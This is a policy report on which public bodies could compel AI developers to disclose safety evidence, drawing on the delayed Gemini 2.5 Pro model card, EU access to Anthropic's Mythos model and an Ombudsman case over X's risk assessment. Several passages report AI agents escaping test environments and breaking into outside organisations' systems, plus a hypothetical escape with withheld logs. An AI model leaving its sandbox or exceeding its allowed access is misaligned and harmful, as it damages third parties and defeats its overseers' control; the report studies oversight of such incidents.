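# Bodies that can compel AI developers to disclose safety evidence and rule on refusals

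## Safety evidence, and what happens when a developer keeps it back

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, and keep most of the results private. A government that wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks, or exactly what a model did in a test that went wrong, usually has to ask the developer. Developers sometimes refuse, answer late, or send a summary instead of the records.

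Several kinds of public body could settle a dispute over withheld safety evidence. An ombudsman investigates complaints and recommends a remedy. An information commissioner can, in some countries, order a public authority to release what it holds. A regulator can demand documents and fine a company that does not supply them. Some investigators can issue subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), and a court can make a ruling that binds everyone involved in the dispute. It is still unsettled which of these bodies suits AI developers, and the answer depends a good deal on what the evidence is, who wants it and who is withholding it.

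### What counts as safety evidence

Safety evidence means access to the model itself and the records that bear on whether it is safe: test results, logs, incident reports, risk assessments, and descriptions of safeguards. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law sets its own threshold for who counts as one.

The model card, which some companies call a system card, is the most familiar and most processed form of safety evidence. The developer writes it for the public, summarizing what the model can do, its known limits and how it performed in safety tests. There may also be a longer report on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Other documents include the risk assessment, in which the company compares its results with the limits it has set for itself, any reports by outside testers, and incident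 reports, which cover occasions when something went wrong. The raw logs are the least processed evidence. They record each command a model issued and each reply it got, often with the text it generated along the way. Model access differs from all of these because it lets an outsider produce new evidence, whereas a reader of documents depends on tests that the company chose to run.

When a developer turns its test logs into a model card, it repeatedly decides what to leave out. For the autonomy tests on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the AI Agent Index, a public database at MIT, lists the test suite, RE-Bench (a set of machine-learning research tasks), and Google's conclusion that the model did not cross the company's own threshold. A reader would need records of the runs themselves to find out whether the testers gave the model enough time or the right tools.

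*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. The areas it named were data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and downstream effects. The report took no position on any particular bill. Its general advice was to trust but verify, by having companies publish information and protecting the whistleblowers and outside evaluators who can check it.

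### Two disputes and five functions

Complaints that safety evidence is secret can refer to either of two disputes. In the first, a developer refuses to give evidence, such as logs, to a public authority. The dispute is over confidential production, which means handing evidence to officials who must keep it secret. In the second, an authority already has the evidence and refuses to release it to the public. Here a journalist or researcher is asking a government office to publish the evidence, in full or in redacted form.

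Remedies that get safety evidence to a regulator rarely get it to the public, and vice versa. Freedom-of-information laws generally bind public authorities, so a commissioner who can open a ministry's files may have no power over a company's. A regulator that obtains a company's logs may have a duty to the company to keep them confidential. The two aims can also conflict, because a company that expects the regulator to publish will fight harder against handing anything over, while a regulator that promises secrecy to get the logs has already given up part of the public's case for seeing them.

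In early December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, was assessing replies from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had left test environments. A spokesperson confirmed this in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. If the Commission refused a researcher's request for those replies, the researcher's dispute would be with the Commission, regardless of the companies' views on disclosure.

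A body that handles either dispute may perform any of five functions without performing the rest.

- **Demanding:** requiring someone to supply evidence.
- **Inspecting:** reading the evidence or testing the model, with enough expertise to understand what turns up.
- **Ruling:** deciding whether a stated reason for refusal is a good one.
- **Publishing:** putting the evidence, or findings drawn from it, before the public.
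- **Punishing:** imposing a cost on someone who refuses or lies.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, cannot compel developers to provide them. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, pointed out that no rulebook obliged developers to share their models with AISI or its American counterpart. A body can also have the power to demand information but lack the capacity to check it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders on this problem. The signatories accept that the Commission can demand information and fine companies, but they worry that the heaviest duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

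Ruling on refusals gets the least attention of the five. If nobody has that job, a company's claim that a log is a trade secret stands until one side gives up or finds a court that will hear the dispute.

### The argument for a compulsory body

The case for giving some public body the power to compel runs through five premises:

1. Developers hold safety evidence that nobody else can produce.
2. They have reasons to withhold some of it.
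3. Voluntary promises do not reliably bring it out.
4. Public decisions improve when an authority receives it.
5. The harm that disclosure might do can be contained.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, and each can be disputed. Someone who accepts them all must still choose between a regulator, an investigator and a court, because the argument doesn't cover that choice.

The claim that only developers can produce the evidence seems right about who can search their records, but it assumes too readily that developers know what those records contain. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of hacking skill and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face itself reconstructed some 17,600 actions, so the victim of an incident can also produce a good deal of evidence. Anthropic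 then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. No outsider could have done that review, but Anthropic apparently had not known about the three cases until it went looking. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon in November that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press.

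Developers may withhold safety evidence because of commercial secrets, the risk of helping attackers, legal liability, embarrassment, or the time it takes to write up the evidence while a rival releases its product. They also have reasons to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both went public about the summer's incidents, and developers share models with British and American testers. Hersey thinks they do so partly to keep stricter rules away. If that is correct, some voluntary disclosure depends on the threat of compulsion, which weakens the argument that voluntary disclosure makes compulsion unnecessary.

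It is hard to show that evidence improves decisions. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it does, citing case studies from consumer products and energy. A sceptic could reply that more evidence does little for an authority that already knows the main fact or has no staff free to read the rest, and could point to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament in May 2026 that the office's own analysis had found significant capabilities in Anthropic's Mythos model, to which it had no access. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, by LaCasse, also relays a report that officials inside the office considered it understaffed. Still, an official who knows that a model is good at hacking does not necessarily know whether its safeguards hold, and outside analysis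 is a poor substitute for testing them on the model.

The weakest premise may be that the material can be contained, since that depends on the recipient as much as on the material. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesman gave no specifics in May when a reporter asked how officials would protect access to a powerful hacking model.

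That leaves voluntary promises, which have the longest public record. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four developers had not yet given the British institute the pre-release access they had agreed to, and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* repeated the report a month later. Two more recent episodes, in which nobody had the power to compel disclosure, give a fuller picture.

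### Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025

On 21 May 2024, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, and to be open about how they assess risk (quoted in Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*). The promise of openness had an exception, as Fortune (2025) noted. Nobody outside the companies was responsible for deciding when that exception applied.

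Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no model card. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, one of its product heads, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had run safety tests, and that a card would follow once the model moved to full production. Days earlier, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had only a brief passage on safety tests, and news outlets differed on whether it ran to six pages or eight. Google said in the card that it would not publish the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. In a 17-page supplement on 28 April, the company reported "significant" but not yet dangerous gains in areas that included hacking, and mentioned outside testers without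 naming them.

In an open letter on 29 August, organised by the activist group PauseAI UK, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, set a fixed timetable for safety reports, and name every government agency and outside party involved in testing, with dates. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI". It then disclosed for the first time, to TIME, that UK AISI had received the model only after its release.

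Whether Google was late depends largely on whether an experimental release counts as a deployment. If it doesn't, Google missed no deadline, and it did publish a longer report in late June. But if a model is deployed once hundreds of millions of people can open it, the public went without the main safety findings for five weeks. The Commitments appointed no one to rule on the question, so Google's reading prevailed by default. The late documents revealed no hidden danger, at least by Google's own account of its tests. The episode supports the claim that developers can interpret voluntary promises loosely, but it is poor evidence that the withheld material was alarming.

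Google was not unusual. TIME noted that xAI had by then published no safety report for Grok 4, released in July, and that OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool had also taken 22 days. Nolan adds that OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI itself had judged that it was "not a frontier model".

Google's timing later improved. On Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, the card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Nobody compelled Google to do this, and defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly cite it. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to the change, and Google remains free to return to its earlier practice.

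### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company let only selected organisations use it. The access programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them patch their systems first. Britain's AISI was the only European authority that got to test the model.

The Commission also wanted access to Mythos but could not compel it, because the AI Office's enforcement powers would begin only in August. By mid-May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, an OpenAI model with similar uses. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, praised OpenAI's transparency and said he would like the same outcome with Anthropic. He also told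 reporters that the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once the enforcement powers began in August.

Two facts complicate calling this a plain refusal. The Decoder reports that Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had actually requested access to Mythos. American officials had also blocked wider distribution on security grounds, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, and EU access needed Washington's approval, which it at first withheld, according to a CNBC report relayed by StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. Even a European body with full powers over Anthropic would have been dealing with a company whose own government had withheld approval.

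At the end of May, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes the talks that followed on the terms, including how the European side would keep the model secure. In June the United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, then relented. On 1 July the Commission conceded that the invitation had still not led to working access, in a statement carried by MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

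Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos for testing on 10 September, about five months after the announcement. By then the model was Mythos 5, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the agency would not get the newest version, 5.1. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute had not received 5.1 either. OpenAI had meanwhile given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

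It is unclear whether the new powers led Anthropic to grant access. They took effect on 2 August, and the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Access followed within weeks, which is consistent with Anthropic yielding to a regulator that could now compel it. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers existed, Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the model went to ENISA, which is not the enforcer. The drawback of negotiating is clearer, because new versions come out every few months and an authority that negotiates all summer ends up inspecting an outdated one.

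### The withheld-logs example

In the hard case, an authority knows that something happened and asks for the records, and the developer refuses and gives its reasons. Neither episode isolates this case, but the following hypothetical example does.

A frontier developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skill on a simulated network that is meant to be sealed off. The model escapes and gets into the systems of two outside organisations. One of them notices and alerts the public authority responsible for AI. The authority asks the developer for the full logs: every command the model issued, the text it generated between commands, the alerts from the monitoring software, and the record of when staff noticed and what they did.

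The developer sends a ten-page summary and withholds the logs. It argues that the logs are trade secrets, because a competitor could learn from them how the company trains and tests its models. It also argues that they are hazardous, because they contain working attack steps against software that other people still run. Its third argument is that the law doesn't cover the logs, because it applies only to models on the market and this one is not.

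Suppose the developer states in its summary that staff stopped the model within an hour of the first alert. An earlier alert may have sat unread for two days without being counted by the author of the summary. The authority could find this out only from the logs, and it cannot tell from the summary whether it needs them.

Each of the three grounds is plausible. Judging the trade-secret claim requires knowing what competitors already know. Judging the hazard claim requires a security specialist to read the logs, and the claim may justify withholding forty pages but not four thousand. The claim about the market is purely a question of law, so a judge could decide it without reading any of the files. If the developer wins on that claim, the other two don't need to be decided.

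Some lawyers made a similar argument to that last ground after the Hugging Face break-in, when they doubted that the AI Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official answered, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission would not apply the rules during a test, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this. OpenAI and Anthropic did reply to the Commission's questions, so the example does not describe either company.

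The other dispute arises some weeks later, when a newspaper asks the authority for a copy of the ten-page summary. The authority, which had promised the developer confidentiality, refuses.

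## Ombudsmen, who inspect and recommend

The newspaper in that example has a grievance against a public office, which is the kind of complaint an ombudsman handles. An ombudsman is an independent official, usually elected by a parliament, who investigates complaints of maladministration, meaning that a public body has broken its rules or treated someone badly. More than 140 states have at least one, according to *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019), a standard for the office from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

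Under that standard, anyone can complain free of charge. The ombudsman can read every relevant document, including confidential ones, and can set officials a deadline for replying. But an ombudsman has only recommendation power, which means it can find a refusal wrong and urge disclosure but cannot legally require it. The office covers public administration, and the Venice Commission would extend it to private companies only where they provide public services.

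The European Ombudsman has a narrower remit. Under the European Parliament's *Statute of the European Ombudsman* (2021), she can take complaints only about the EU's own institutions and agencies, so she could take one about how the Commission deals with OpenAI but not one about OpenAI itself. The institution under inquiry has to give her the documents she asks for, with extra conditions for classified material, and she may not pass them to the complainant or the public without its consent. If she makes a recommendation, the institution has three months to answer, or up to five with an extension. If it won't cooperate with her inquiry, she can tell the European Parliament.

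### Ombudsmen whose rulings bind a company

Ombudsmen in some industries have more power. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles customers' complaints against banks, insurers and similar firms, and its rulings can bind those firms. The firms fund it through a levy.

The scheme's power to bind firms comes from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. An authorised financial firm falls under the scheme's compulsory jurisdiction for activities that the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has specified. The ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". Only the customer can choose whether to accept the decision, and acceptance makes it final for both sides. If the customer rejects it, the firm owes nothing under it and the customer can still go to court. However, the law firm RPC reported in *FOS in focus* that the Court of Appeal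 had ruled that a customer who accepts the maximum award cannot then sue for the rest of the loss.

The Financial Ombudsman Service says its maximum award for recent conduct rose to £455,000 in April 2026. The ombudsman can also direct a firm to take particular steps, and the customer can ask a court for an injunction if it doesn't. The ombudsman's power to demand any document needed to decide the complaint is more relevant to safety evidence. If a firm withholds one without a reasonable excuse, the High Court can treat the firm and its directors as if they were in contempt of court.

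In other industry schemes, the ombudsman's authority comes from membership. According to the Furniture & Home Improvement Ombudsman's *Are the Ombudsman's decisions binding?*, its decisions bind businesses because they joined and accepted its rules. The decisions presumably don't bind a shop that never joined.

Binding power has also caused trouble for the financial scheme. In the UK government's *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026), ministers said they wanted to stop it acting as a "quasi-regulator". They plan to require it to find in favour of firms that have met the relevant FCA rules, and they want it to have more freedom to leave very complex cases to the courts. Some firms also asked for a formal right of appeal, while some consumer groups doubted that the existing test was enough of a problem to justify changing it. A bill was going through Parliament in August, according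 to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Modernising Redress Factsheet* (2026). Companies seem to accept loose, informal judgment more readily when they can ignore the result.

### X's risk assessment: case 1746/2024/MIG

A social media case closely parallels a dispute over AI safety evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to send the Commission a yearly report assessing the risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. X, formerly Twitter, delivered its first on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for a copy. The correspondence is public as Fanta (2023), *X's DSA risk assessment*.

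The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests, and Fanta appealed the next day. The Commission had until 30 November to reply, according to its acknowledgement, but replied on 20 June 2024. In the meantime it had opened a formal investigation into X, based partly on the report. It now refused on a broader ground, a general presumption of non-disclosure, which lets an authority refuse a whole class of documents without examining each one.

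Fanta complained to the European Ombudsman, then Emily O'Reilly, on 19 September 2024. Her office opened an inquiry eight days later. *The European Commission's refusal to give public access* (European Ombudsman, 2024) asked the Commission to send the report within a week, preferably by encrypted email. Her staff then read the report. Lawyers call this private inspection, in which the adjudicator reads the disputed document before ruling, without showing it to the party that wants it. By 15 November, O'Reilly had reached the preliminary view, published as a letter (European Ombudsman, 2024), that the blanket refusal was maladministration.

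On 27 November, the last day the DSA allowed, X itself published a redacted version. Fanta objected that X had blacked out key parts, so the inquiry continued.

The Commission rejected O'Reilly's view in March 2025. On 3 November Teresa Anjinho, who by then held the office, issued a formal recommendation, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. She asked the Commission to assess this particular report, including the passages X had blacked out, to release as much as it could, and to give specific reasons for anything it held back. The European Commission (2026) refused again in a reply dated 19 February, 16 days after her deadline. Anjinho closed the case on 7 May with a finding of maladministration, in the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026).

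That decision came 31 months and 11 days after Fanta's request. Almost 12 of those months passed before he complained, mostly while he waited for the Commission to decide his appeal. The inquiry took the other 19 and a half months, and the Commission spent seven or eight of those writing its two replies.

Much of the argument was about what kind of document the report was. EU courts have accepted general presumptions against disclosure for files on state aid, mergers and fraud investigations, where the law gives outsiders no right to see the file. The Commission argued that DSA investigations work the same way, because the company under investigation may see the file, the public may not, and officials must keep the company's information secret. The European Ombudsman answered that the DSA orders platforms to publish these reports, by a deadline that applies whether or not the Commission is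 investigating. The Ombudsman's argument seems better, but it depends on the duty to publish and would be much weaker for a document that a company gives a regulator in confidence.

The Commission pointed out that platforms may redact confidential passages before publishing the reports, which suggests that the reports contain commercial secrets. O'Reilly and Anjinho both replied that a report meant for publication can hardly be secret throughout. The Commission also worried that if it consulted X and X didn't answer, officials would have to judge highly sensitive material themselves, and X might sue. Anjinho replied that this reasoning would prevent the release of any document written by an outsider, and that judging such material is part of the Commission's job under the EU's law on access to documents.

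The Commission also said that disclosure would invite interference in its open investigation and make platforms and informants less willing to cooperate. The European Ombudsman found this unlikely, since the law requires platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine them if they don't. Her reasoning is convincing for platforms but doesn't address informants, who may have no duty to come forward.

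On the public interest, Fanta compared the report to a health inspector's report on a restaurant, whose customers ought to know what it is doing to protect them. The Commission at first held that letting the investigation finish undisturbed served the public better. In 2026 it went further and called the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance a private interest, like a defendant's interest in papers for his own defence. This is hard to reconcile with its letter of March 2025, where it acknowledged a "prominent public interest" behind the DSA's publication rules. Anjinho rejected the Commission's claim, citing identity theft, sexual violence and harm to children's rights as risks that large platforms can enable.

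Even if Fanta had won completely, the Commission might have released little new text. It said that it had not contested X's redactions, and Anjinho had already acknowledged that the public might therefore have everything the Commission would be willing to release. Her staff had seen the full text, but she never said that any particular redacted passage should be released. She condemned the Commission for failing to examine the text.

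The Commission had meanwhile added a presumption covering DSA documents to its own access rules. Challenges to those rules were pending before the EU's General Court when Anjinho made her recommendation, and she declined to take a position on them until the court had decided.

### Publicity as pressure

The best argument for an ombudsman is that the process is cheap for the complainant and the office can see confidential documents. Fanta needed no lawyer and paid no fee, and the Venice Commission defends the office partly as a service for people who cannot afford to go to court. Within weeks, the European Commission had let the Ombudsman's staff read a report that it would not show to Fanta even in part. An institution has less to fear from a reader who can neither publish a document nor order its release. That could matter a good deal when the document is a log full of working attack steps.

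The inquiry also made the Commission state that it checks the redactions platforms make, which Fanta could not have learned from the refusal. The Commission had argued that disclosure would disturb an independent audit of X, but it dropped that argument after Anjinho answered it.

But after the explanations, an ombudsman has only publicity left. The European Ombudsman's press release, *Ombudswoman regrets Commission's handling of access request for X's assessment* (2026), drew coverage such as The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* (2026). By then the Commission had known for almost 18 months that the Ombudsman's office considered its refusal maladministration, and most of the correspondence was going to be published on the Ombudsman's website anyway. The Commission had evidently decided it could tolerate the criticism. The only text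 that reached the public came from X, which had a legal deadline to meet.

One case cannot show how often this happens. Reported cases are also a skewed sample, because there is little to report when an institution gives way early. Studies that compare recommendations with binding orders are a better guide to the general rate.

There is less evidence about companies. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the campaign groups Liberties and EPD, compared how platforms' first and second rounds of published risk reports covered elections and public debate, and found no substantive change. If that is right, a year of public exposure changed little, although no ombudsman had been pressing the platforms and the groups were hardly neutral. Google may be a counterexample, since its timing improved after the parliamentarians' letter.

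Publicity is also likely to fail when it matters most, because a company will compare the embarrassment of refusing with the embarrassment of what the records contain. A little criticism may be enough to get dull records released. But if the records show that a serious alert went unread for two days, a headline about secrecy is less embarrassing than releasing them. Outsiders may infer from repeated refusals that the company is hiding something, but a developer whose logs really are dangerous to release would also keep refusing.

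### The withheld logs

A classical ombudsman could do very little about the developer's refusal to hand its logs to the authority, because the developer is not a public body and a model still in testing provides no public service. One of the hacked organisations could complain that the authority had been too passive, and the ombudsman could then read the authority's file and recommend that it press harder. But the file would contain only the ten-page summary and some letters, and the developer would still have the logs containing the unread alert.

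An industry ombudsman on the British financial model could get further if a legislature created one and made developers submit to it, since they could stay out of a voluntary scheme. A hacked organisation could complain about its losses, the ombudsman could demand the logs to decide the complaint, and a court could punish a refusal. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* obliges the financial scheme's operator to pass on information that might help the FCA. If an AI scheme copied that duty, the logs might also reach the authority. All of this would depend on a victim choosing to complain, and on the ombudsman being willing to keep a highly technical case of the sort that British ministers would rather see in court.

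Neither kind of ombudsman is well placed to settle the developer's argument that the law doesn't cover unreleased models. A classical ombudsman could only give an opinion on it, and the British financial scheme decides what is fair between a firm and its customer, not what the law covers.

The newspaper's request for the summary suits a classical ombudsman much better. The ombudsman could read all ten pages, check whether the authority had read them before refusing, and recommend releasing the harmless parts. O'Reilly's point that the DSA's secrecy rule covers only sensitive information would help the newspaper if the same reading applied to the authority's own rules. Her strongest argument would not apply, because nothing in the example obliges the developer to publish its summary.

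If the authority still said no, the newspaper would have a finding in its favour but no document. It might also have missed its chance to sue, because under the European Parliament's statute a complaint to the Ombudsman does not extend the time limit for going to court. The Ombudsman can also drop a complaint once the same facts are before a judge. A newspaper dealing with an EU authority would therefore have to decide early whether to seek a free opinion from the Ombudsman or a binding ruling from a court.

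## Information commissioners, who can order release

In several countries the newspaper could get a ruling that is both cheap and binding from an information commissioner, an independent official who handles complaints about refused requests for government records. *Insight on Oversight* (Holsen and Pasquier, 2012) traces the office to the ombudsman tradition and counts roughly 30 at national level by 2012, starting with Canada's in 1983. Unlike an ombudsman, a commissioner specialises in access to information and so soon becomes familiar with the usual excuses for refusing requests.

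Information commissioners have different powers in different countries. Those in Germany and Switzerland can only recommend disclosure, as an ombudsman does. Those in the UK and India have order-making power, which means they can issue legally binding orders to disclose, usually open to appeal.

### Three ways to enforce an access law

*Enforcement Models* (Neuman, 2009), a paper for the World Bank Institute, sorts countries by who hears the first appeal outside the authority that refused the request.

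In her first model, the requester goes straight to court, as in the United States. The court considers the refusal afresh, and it can investigate widely, order release and punish an authority that disobeys. But few people can afford to sue over a document, and Neuman thought officials who know this may refuse requests more freely.

In Neuman's second model, a commissioner or a specialist tribunal issues binding orders, as in Scotland and India. Requesters need no lawyer and usually pay nothing, and the written rulings become precedents that can settle later disputes early. But these bodies can become as formal as courts. Jamaica's appeals tribunal required people to set out in writing their grounds, their witnesses and the findings they disputed, which Neuman considered in some ways more onerous than going to court. Enforcing an order against an authority that defies it also requires going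 to court.

In her third model, a commissioner or ombudsman can only make recommendations. This is the quickest and least formal arrangement. Hungarians could choose between a court's binding order and an information ombudsman's opinion, and most chose the opinion because the courts were slow.

Neuman expected the evidence to favour the second model. Practitioners who shared their experiences in 2026 described much the same trade-off, according to mySociety's *What makes Freedom of Information work in practice?* (2026). They found courts slow and expensive, ombudsmen cheap but unable to make binding decisions, and commissioners effective but short of resources.

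### A binding case, from refusal to contempt

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 is one example of a process that can end in a binding order. Scotland has its own act and commissioner. An authority has 20 working days to answer a request, and if it refuses, it must name the exemption it relies on. The requester's next step is to ask the authority for an internal review. According to mySociety's *FOI and appeals to the regulator* (2021), roughly a quarter of internal reviews in central government led to the release of more information.

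A requester who is still dissatisfied can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its staff settle many complaints informally. Holsen and Pasquier report that the ICO closed over half of the 3,374 appeals it received in 2009–10 without a formal investigation.

If the case continues, the ICO asks the authority for its reasons and for the disputed document. If the authority doesn't provide them, the ICO can serve an information notice, a formal demand that the courts will enforce. ICO staff then inspect the document in private. All ten commissioners in Holsen and Pasquier's 2012 comparison have the right to see documents relevant to an appeal.

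The authority has to justify its refusal because the requester, who hasn't seen the text, can hardly argue about its contents. India's law reflects this by requiring the official who refused to speak first at the hearing. Scotland's commissioner applied the same principle when an authority claimed that releasing details of its funding from Chinese organisations would harm its commercial interests. *Open Update*, the Scottish Information Commissioner's newsletter, concluded from the case that such claims must be specific and backed by evidence.

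Most exemptions in the UK act are subject to a public-interest test. Even when such an exemption applies, the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in keeping the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure, so a tie favours release. A few exemptions are absolute, so the act requires no such weighing. One covers information that somebody gave the authority in confidence, although judges consider the public interest when they decide whether a duty of confidence holds.

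A well-prepared requester can win on the public interest test. In a 2025 Scottish case under the environmental information rules, the authority had a ground for refusing the request, which was "manifestly unreasonable". The Scottish Information Commissioner still found for the requester, who had argued the public interest in detail while the authority treated the question casually.

The ICO can order an authority to release some passages of a document and let it black out others. It issues a decision notice with the steps the authority must take and a deadline. Either side can appeal to a tribunal, and from there to higher courts on points of law. Neuman knew of no other country that had both a commissioner with binding powers and an information tribunal, and she blamed this combination for the high rate of appeals. If the authority neither appeals nor complies, the ICO can refer the matter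 to the High Court, which can treat the failure as contempt.

A cabinet minister can also override an order against a government department by signing a certificate stating that he or she believes, on reasonable grounds, that the department complied with the act. Ministers first used this veto in 2009, to withhold Cabinet minutes about the Attorney General's advice on the Iraq war. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a veto on releasing Prince Charles's letters to ministers. The leading judgment held that a minister could not overrule a court simply because he disagreed with it.

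The Scottish veto is narrower, and mySociety reported in 2021 that nobody had used it. By 2025 a committee was asking the public whether to abolish it (Scottish Information Commissioner, 2025). A veto matters for safety evidence because a government may itself want the evidence kept secret, for security reasons or to stay on good terms with a developer.

### Whether binding power makes a difference

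Campaigners for access laws mostly agree that a commissioner should be able to issue orders. Holsen and Pasquier (2015), in *More Power to You?*, tested that belief on four offices whose laws took effect within 18 months of one another. The commissioners in Scotland and India could issue orders, while those in Germany and Switzerland could only recommend. Holsen and Pasquier held 37 interviews between September 2010 and March 2011 with commissioners' staff, officials, people who had appealed and outside experts.

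Researchers found that roughly the same share of appeals ended in disclosure in Switzerland as in Scotland. They published no percentages and had too little data on outcomes to include India or Germany in that comparison.

Their explanation is that a commissioner's legal power matters less than how the commissioner uses it. The Scottish commissioner had never taken an authority to court for contempt. His staff preferred settlements and saved formal decisions for serious failures and cases that would set a precedent. Settlements accounted for 37% of the appeals closed during investigation in 2010. The Swiss commissioner could read confidential documents and bring both sides together, and he joined the hardest mediations himself. The German commissioner could send a formal complaint directly to the head of a ministry, and one outside expert they interviewed thought his rank helped because one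 head of department was then speaking to another.

Indian officials often ignored binding orders to release information. Holsen and Pasquier cite a 2009 study of more than 7,500 decisions by the Central Information Commission, which found that officials eventually obeyed only 20% to 30% of the decisions that required full disclosure. The commission could fine individual officials, but another study found that it did so in just 0.3% of cases. It also had no way to collect a fine if an official refused to pay. Some commissioners apparently feared being humiliated if they issued penalties that everyone ignored.

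The Indian evidence is good reason to doubt that a legal power to order release is enough by itself. The matching success rates of appeals in Switzerland and Scotland are harder to interpret. A count of appeals that ended in disclosure doesn't show how much of each document was released. Scottish authorities may also release the easy documents early because they know an order could follow. If so, the commissioner gets the harder cases, and an equal success rate would hide a real effect of binding power. The Scottish commissioner's staff thought the power mattered, recalling that authorities had largely ignored a 1994 code on openness that had no legal force. Holsen and Pasquier warn that four offices are a small sample and that they left legal and bureaucratic traditions out of the study.

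More recent Swiss figures are encouraging. The commissioner's office (FDPIC) reports in *The FoIA turns 20* that 76% of 82 mediation sessions in 2024 and 73% of 97 in 2025 ended in agreement. But these figures measure agreement, not how much was released, and a requester can agree to much less than the whole document.

Offices that can issue orders also differ in how often they side with authorities. Between 2015 and 2019 the ICO wholly upheld the authority's refusal in 53% of its decisions, compared with 34% in Scotland, according to mySociety. mySociety suggests the gap may come from Scotland's stricter test of harm or from a difference in attitude between the two regulators. *Insight into oversight* (2012), a Lausanne doctoral thesis on the same four offices as Holsen and Pasquier's study, ranked a commissioner's leadership and resources above formal powers, which fits the second explanation.

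### Canada's case for orders, and its record since 2019

Until 2019, Canada's information commissioner could only recommend that institutions release records. In *Strengthening oversight* (Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, 2015), she argued, after more than 10,000 investigations, that this gave institutions no incentive to disclose promptly. If an institution rejected her recommendation, she or the requester had to go to court. The court then considered the case afresh, and the institution could bring new evidence or even claim new exemptions. If she could issue binding orders, an institution that wanted to keep resisting would have to go to court itself. It would also have to present its best evidence to her at the start, because the court would review only the record she had before her.

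The main argument against letting commissioners make orders is that it turns a mediator into a judge. One official told Holsen and Pasquier that the drafters of the Swiss law considered the two roles incompatible. The drafters also feared that officials would become afraid of the commissioner, which would hurt the relationship that mediation relies on. An official may well speak less frankly to someone who could later rule against the department. The Canadian commissioner replied that mediation works better when both sides know an order may follow, and Scotland's many settlements support her view. But the Swiss commissioner reaches agreements without that threat, so the power to make orders seems compatible with mediation but not essential to it.

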